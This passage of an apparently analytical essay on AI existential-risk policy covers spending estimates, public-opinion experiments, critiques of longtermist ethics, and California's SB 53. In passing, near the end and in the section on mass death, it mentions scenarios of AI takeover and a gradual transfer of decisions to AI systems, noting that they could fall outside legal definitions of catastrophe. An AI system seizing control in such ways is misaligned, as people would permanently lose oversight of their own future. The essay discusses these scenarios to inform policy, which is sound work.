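The 0.1-point figure is a judgement, and they defend it only by saying that it sets a low bar. The measures would still break even at 0.062 points. A bigger limitation here is that at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise is for AI, and most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. The case for the AI spending is still strong on their figures, because it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

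Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers only the risk from AI. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

How much people should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years, and at most half of that risk is avoidable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Under these assumptions, people who care only about themselves should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how the answer changes when one assumption is changed at a time.

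| Assumption | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Main example | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

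The 8.1% is an average of the best budgets for millions of different worlds, in each of which people know how dangerous AI is and how well spending works. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing either, so the figure should not be read as a recommended budget. Nobody has measured how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove, and it is hard to see how safety researchers could usefully spend several per cent of GDP at short notice.

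### Why this priority has a limit

In Jones's main example, the best budget falls to zero once the risk drops below about 0.25%, because even the first dollar would then buy too little safety to be worth spending. Someone who held the absolute rule would keep spending at any level of risk, as would almost anyone who counted Bostrom's 10^16 future lives. Adding those lives to Jones's model makes the best budget about 99% of GDP.

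Shulman and Thornley say the argument from future lives "overshoots" because it would justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, whose residents would live in permanent isolation in case they had to rebuild civilisation. No democratic government could maintain such a policy. On the conservative figures above, by contrast, the US should refuse to pay $1 trillion on its own for a 0.1-point cut in risk, though it might share the cost with other countries.

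A cost-benefit test also lets a government fund several priorities at once. If the government valued every life in the world at $7 million, the foundation director's extinction proposal would be worth $56 billion and the attack proposal $700 billion. Each costs $100 million, so a government with enough money should pay for both. The director has to choose between them only because her budget is small.

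Shulman and Thornley argue that such a policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that put future generations first. One of their reasons is that safety measures overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Whichever measure is adopted first removes half a percentage point of risk, but the other then removes only a quarter of a point. Expensive measures therefore reduce the risk by less once the cheap ones that pass the test are in place.

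This is plausible for pandemics but less so for AI, where the most effective measure might be a long delay. The two policies could lead to very different decisions about how long to wait. A delay could greatly harm people alive now, and Bostrom's figures for its length ranged from ten months to 10 million years, depending on whether future people were counted.

Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. A government trying to save living people should therefore spend heavily on preventing nuclear war, while one that put humanity's survival first would move some of that money to AI and pandemics.

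The public case is a case for preventing mass death. Under it, a war that kills everyone counts for hardly more than one that kills 99% of people, and the 2040 takeover, in which hardly anyone dies, counts for nothing. Shulman and Thornley leave some room for other concerns by including what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. If each American would give $5 a year to help humanity recover from a disaster, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. It could use the same method to estimate what people would pay to keep control of their future.

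### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Many critics of the statement thought it would distract from harms that AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on judging risks in public debate, quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were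 and how much they would matter.

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Every group in that experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

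This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that frightening headlines make people care less about bias or lost jobs. But participants read the headlines once and answered immediately. The critics were also worried about the effects of years of coverage and about how legislators and funders use limited time and money. Hoes cautiously concludes in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

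Talk of extinction may also move few people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that it has not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Their finding is useful to campaigners, but it has no bearing on how much a government should spend on each danger.

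### Whether fear of extinction makes people impatient

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, suggest that admitting the danger could backfire for an economic reason. People value the future less if they might not live to see it. Parents can partly make up for their own mortality by caring about their children, but extinction would take the children too. In the model, if the population is constant and M is the yearly chance of extinction, a family that cares about its descendants as much as itself gives a benefit t years away a weight of

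(1 − M)^t

A benefit 30 years away keeps 97% of its value if the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%, and 74% if the risk is 1%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe the risk is higher will invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction.

They allow one exception, for people who believe that a particular measure would lower the risk. That exception covers most of the decisions that matter here, since hardly anyone would fund a safety programme without expecting it to lower the risk. People who think the risk is zero are as patient as anyone can be in the model, but they have no reason to pay to reduce it.

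The paradox also depends on treating extinction as the only reason to discount the future. On that assumption, a treaty that permanently cut the yearly risk by a tenth would be worth 111 years of present wellbeing if the risk were 0.1% a year, but only 11 years if it were 1%, so greater danger weakens the case for the treaty. This is close to Thorstad's point that danger shortens the future one might save. But if people also discount the future by 3% a year, the treaty is worth about 0.11 years at the lower risk and 0.66 at the higher one, so greater danger makes it six times as valuable.

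Growiec and Prettner's mechanism is more convincing for investments that don't reduce extinction risk, such as a railway that takes 30 years to pay for itself. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it remains an open question whether people who read about AI risk become less patient.

### Whose values decide

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to the ethics behind much existential risk research. They say that the field's most influential works combine total utilitarianism, an overwhelming concern for the far future, and transhumanism (the view that exploring ways of living beyond the human has value). Few people hold all three views. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

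Cremer and Kemp think these values have influenced the definitions. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach advanced technology as an existential catastrophe, so a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would fall into the same category as one that died in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study how catastrophes might happen separately from why extinction would be bad, and they want a wider public to help judge which risks are worth taking. They answer the objection that scholars are only exploring ideas by saying that these scholars already advise governments and have influenced a report by the UN Secretary-General.

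This criticism largely does not apply to the 2023 statement, which names extinction and includes no theory of the future's value. Shulman and Thornley also answer part of it. They say that people who care most about the far future should try to persuade their fellow citizens, but should not push governments to spend more than those citizens are willing to pay. Someone who believed that 10^16 lives were at stake would be tempted to break that commitment. Shulman and Thornley reply that she has moral reasons to respect other people's preferences, and that a reputation for going too far would reduce her influence.

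Separating the facts from the ethics works well for forecasting, but it isn't enough to decide how to spend a budget. Suppose a panel of scientists finds a 1% chance that an AI system kills everyone and a 2% chance that a virus kills half the world, after which humanity would recover. The expected death toll is 80 million in both cases. If a government can remove only one of these dangers, its choice depends on whether extinction is bad for reasons beyond the number of deaths, which the panel cannot answer. Opinion polls may not answer it either, since Coleman and colleagues' surveys produced inconsistent answers about how high a priority preventing extinction should be. That is a reason to prefer Cremer and Kemp's other suggestion, that members of the public should discuss such questions at length before being asked for their verdict.

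### Whether AI safety means preventing catastrophe

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) say that many researchers treat "AI safety" as mainly the prevention of future catastrophes. They would apply the term to all work that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. The term matters because it affects who gets funding and whom politicians consult.

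They point out that the same research often serves both purposes. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text the models learned from. Researchers can also test their ideas more easily on systems that exist. And if safety meant only preventing future disasters, companies could talk about safety while resisting rules on the harm their products do now.

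One worry is that catastrophic risks would get less attention in a broader field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it reduced harm more than other work, though they suspect it wouldn't reduce harm more.

Their argument depends on a broader field ranking projects correctly. They compare a narrow field with one defined as funding whatever prevents the most harm, which is bound to look better. Real funders can see the effects of work on present harms much more easily, so they might neglect a rare disaster even if preventing it would do more good. Setting aside some money for catastrophic risks would guard against that without denying that bias is a safety problem.

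### What the law covers

Legislators have defined catastrophe to include harms far less severe than extinction. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires large AI developers to disclose how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

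ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statutory text, which defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A California State Assembly analysis adds that the harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with making weapons. An earlier version of the bill set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that a developer counts as large if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

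Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that SB 53 is aimed more at catastrophic risk than at bias, misinformation or privacy. That focus is closer to what the signatories of the 2023 statement wanted than to what Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not distinguish extinction from a catastrophe with 50 victims, though extinction would kill 160 million times as many people.

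A low threshold can still help prevent extinction. An AI system that could help someone kill billions of people could presumably help someone kill 51, so a company that looks carefully for the smaller danger has a better chance of noticing the larger one. But the company may look only for dangers that resemble past accidents and attacks, because those are easier to study.

The definition fits disempowerment badly. An AI takeover that killed or injured no more than 50 people and destroyed little property would not meet the threshold, even if people never regained control. A gradual transfer of decisions to AI systems over 30 years would not meet it either, because there would be no single incident.
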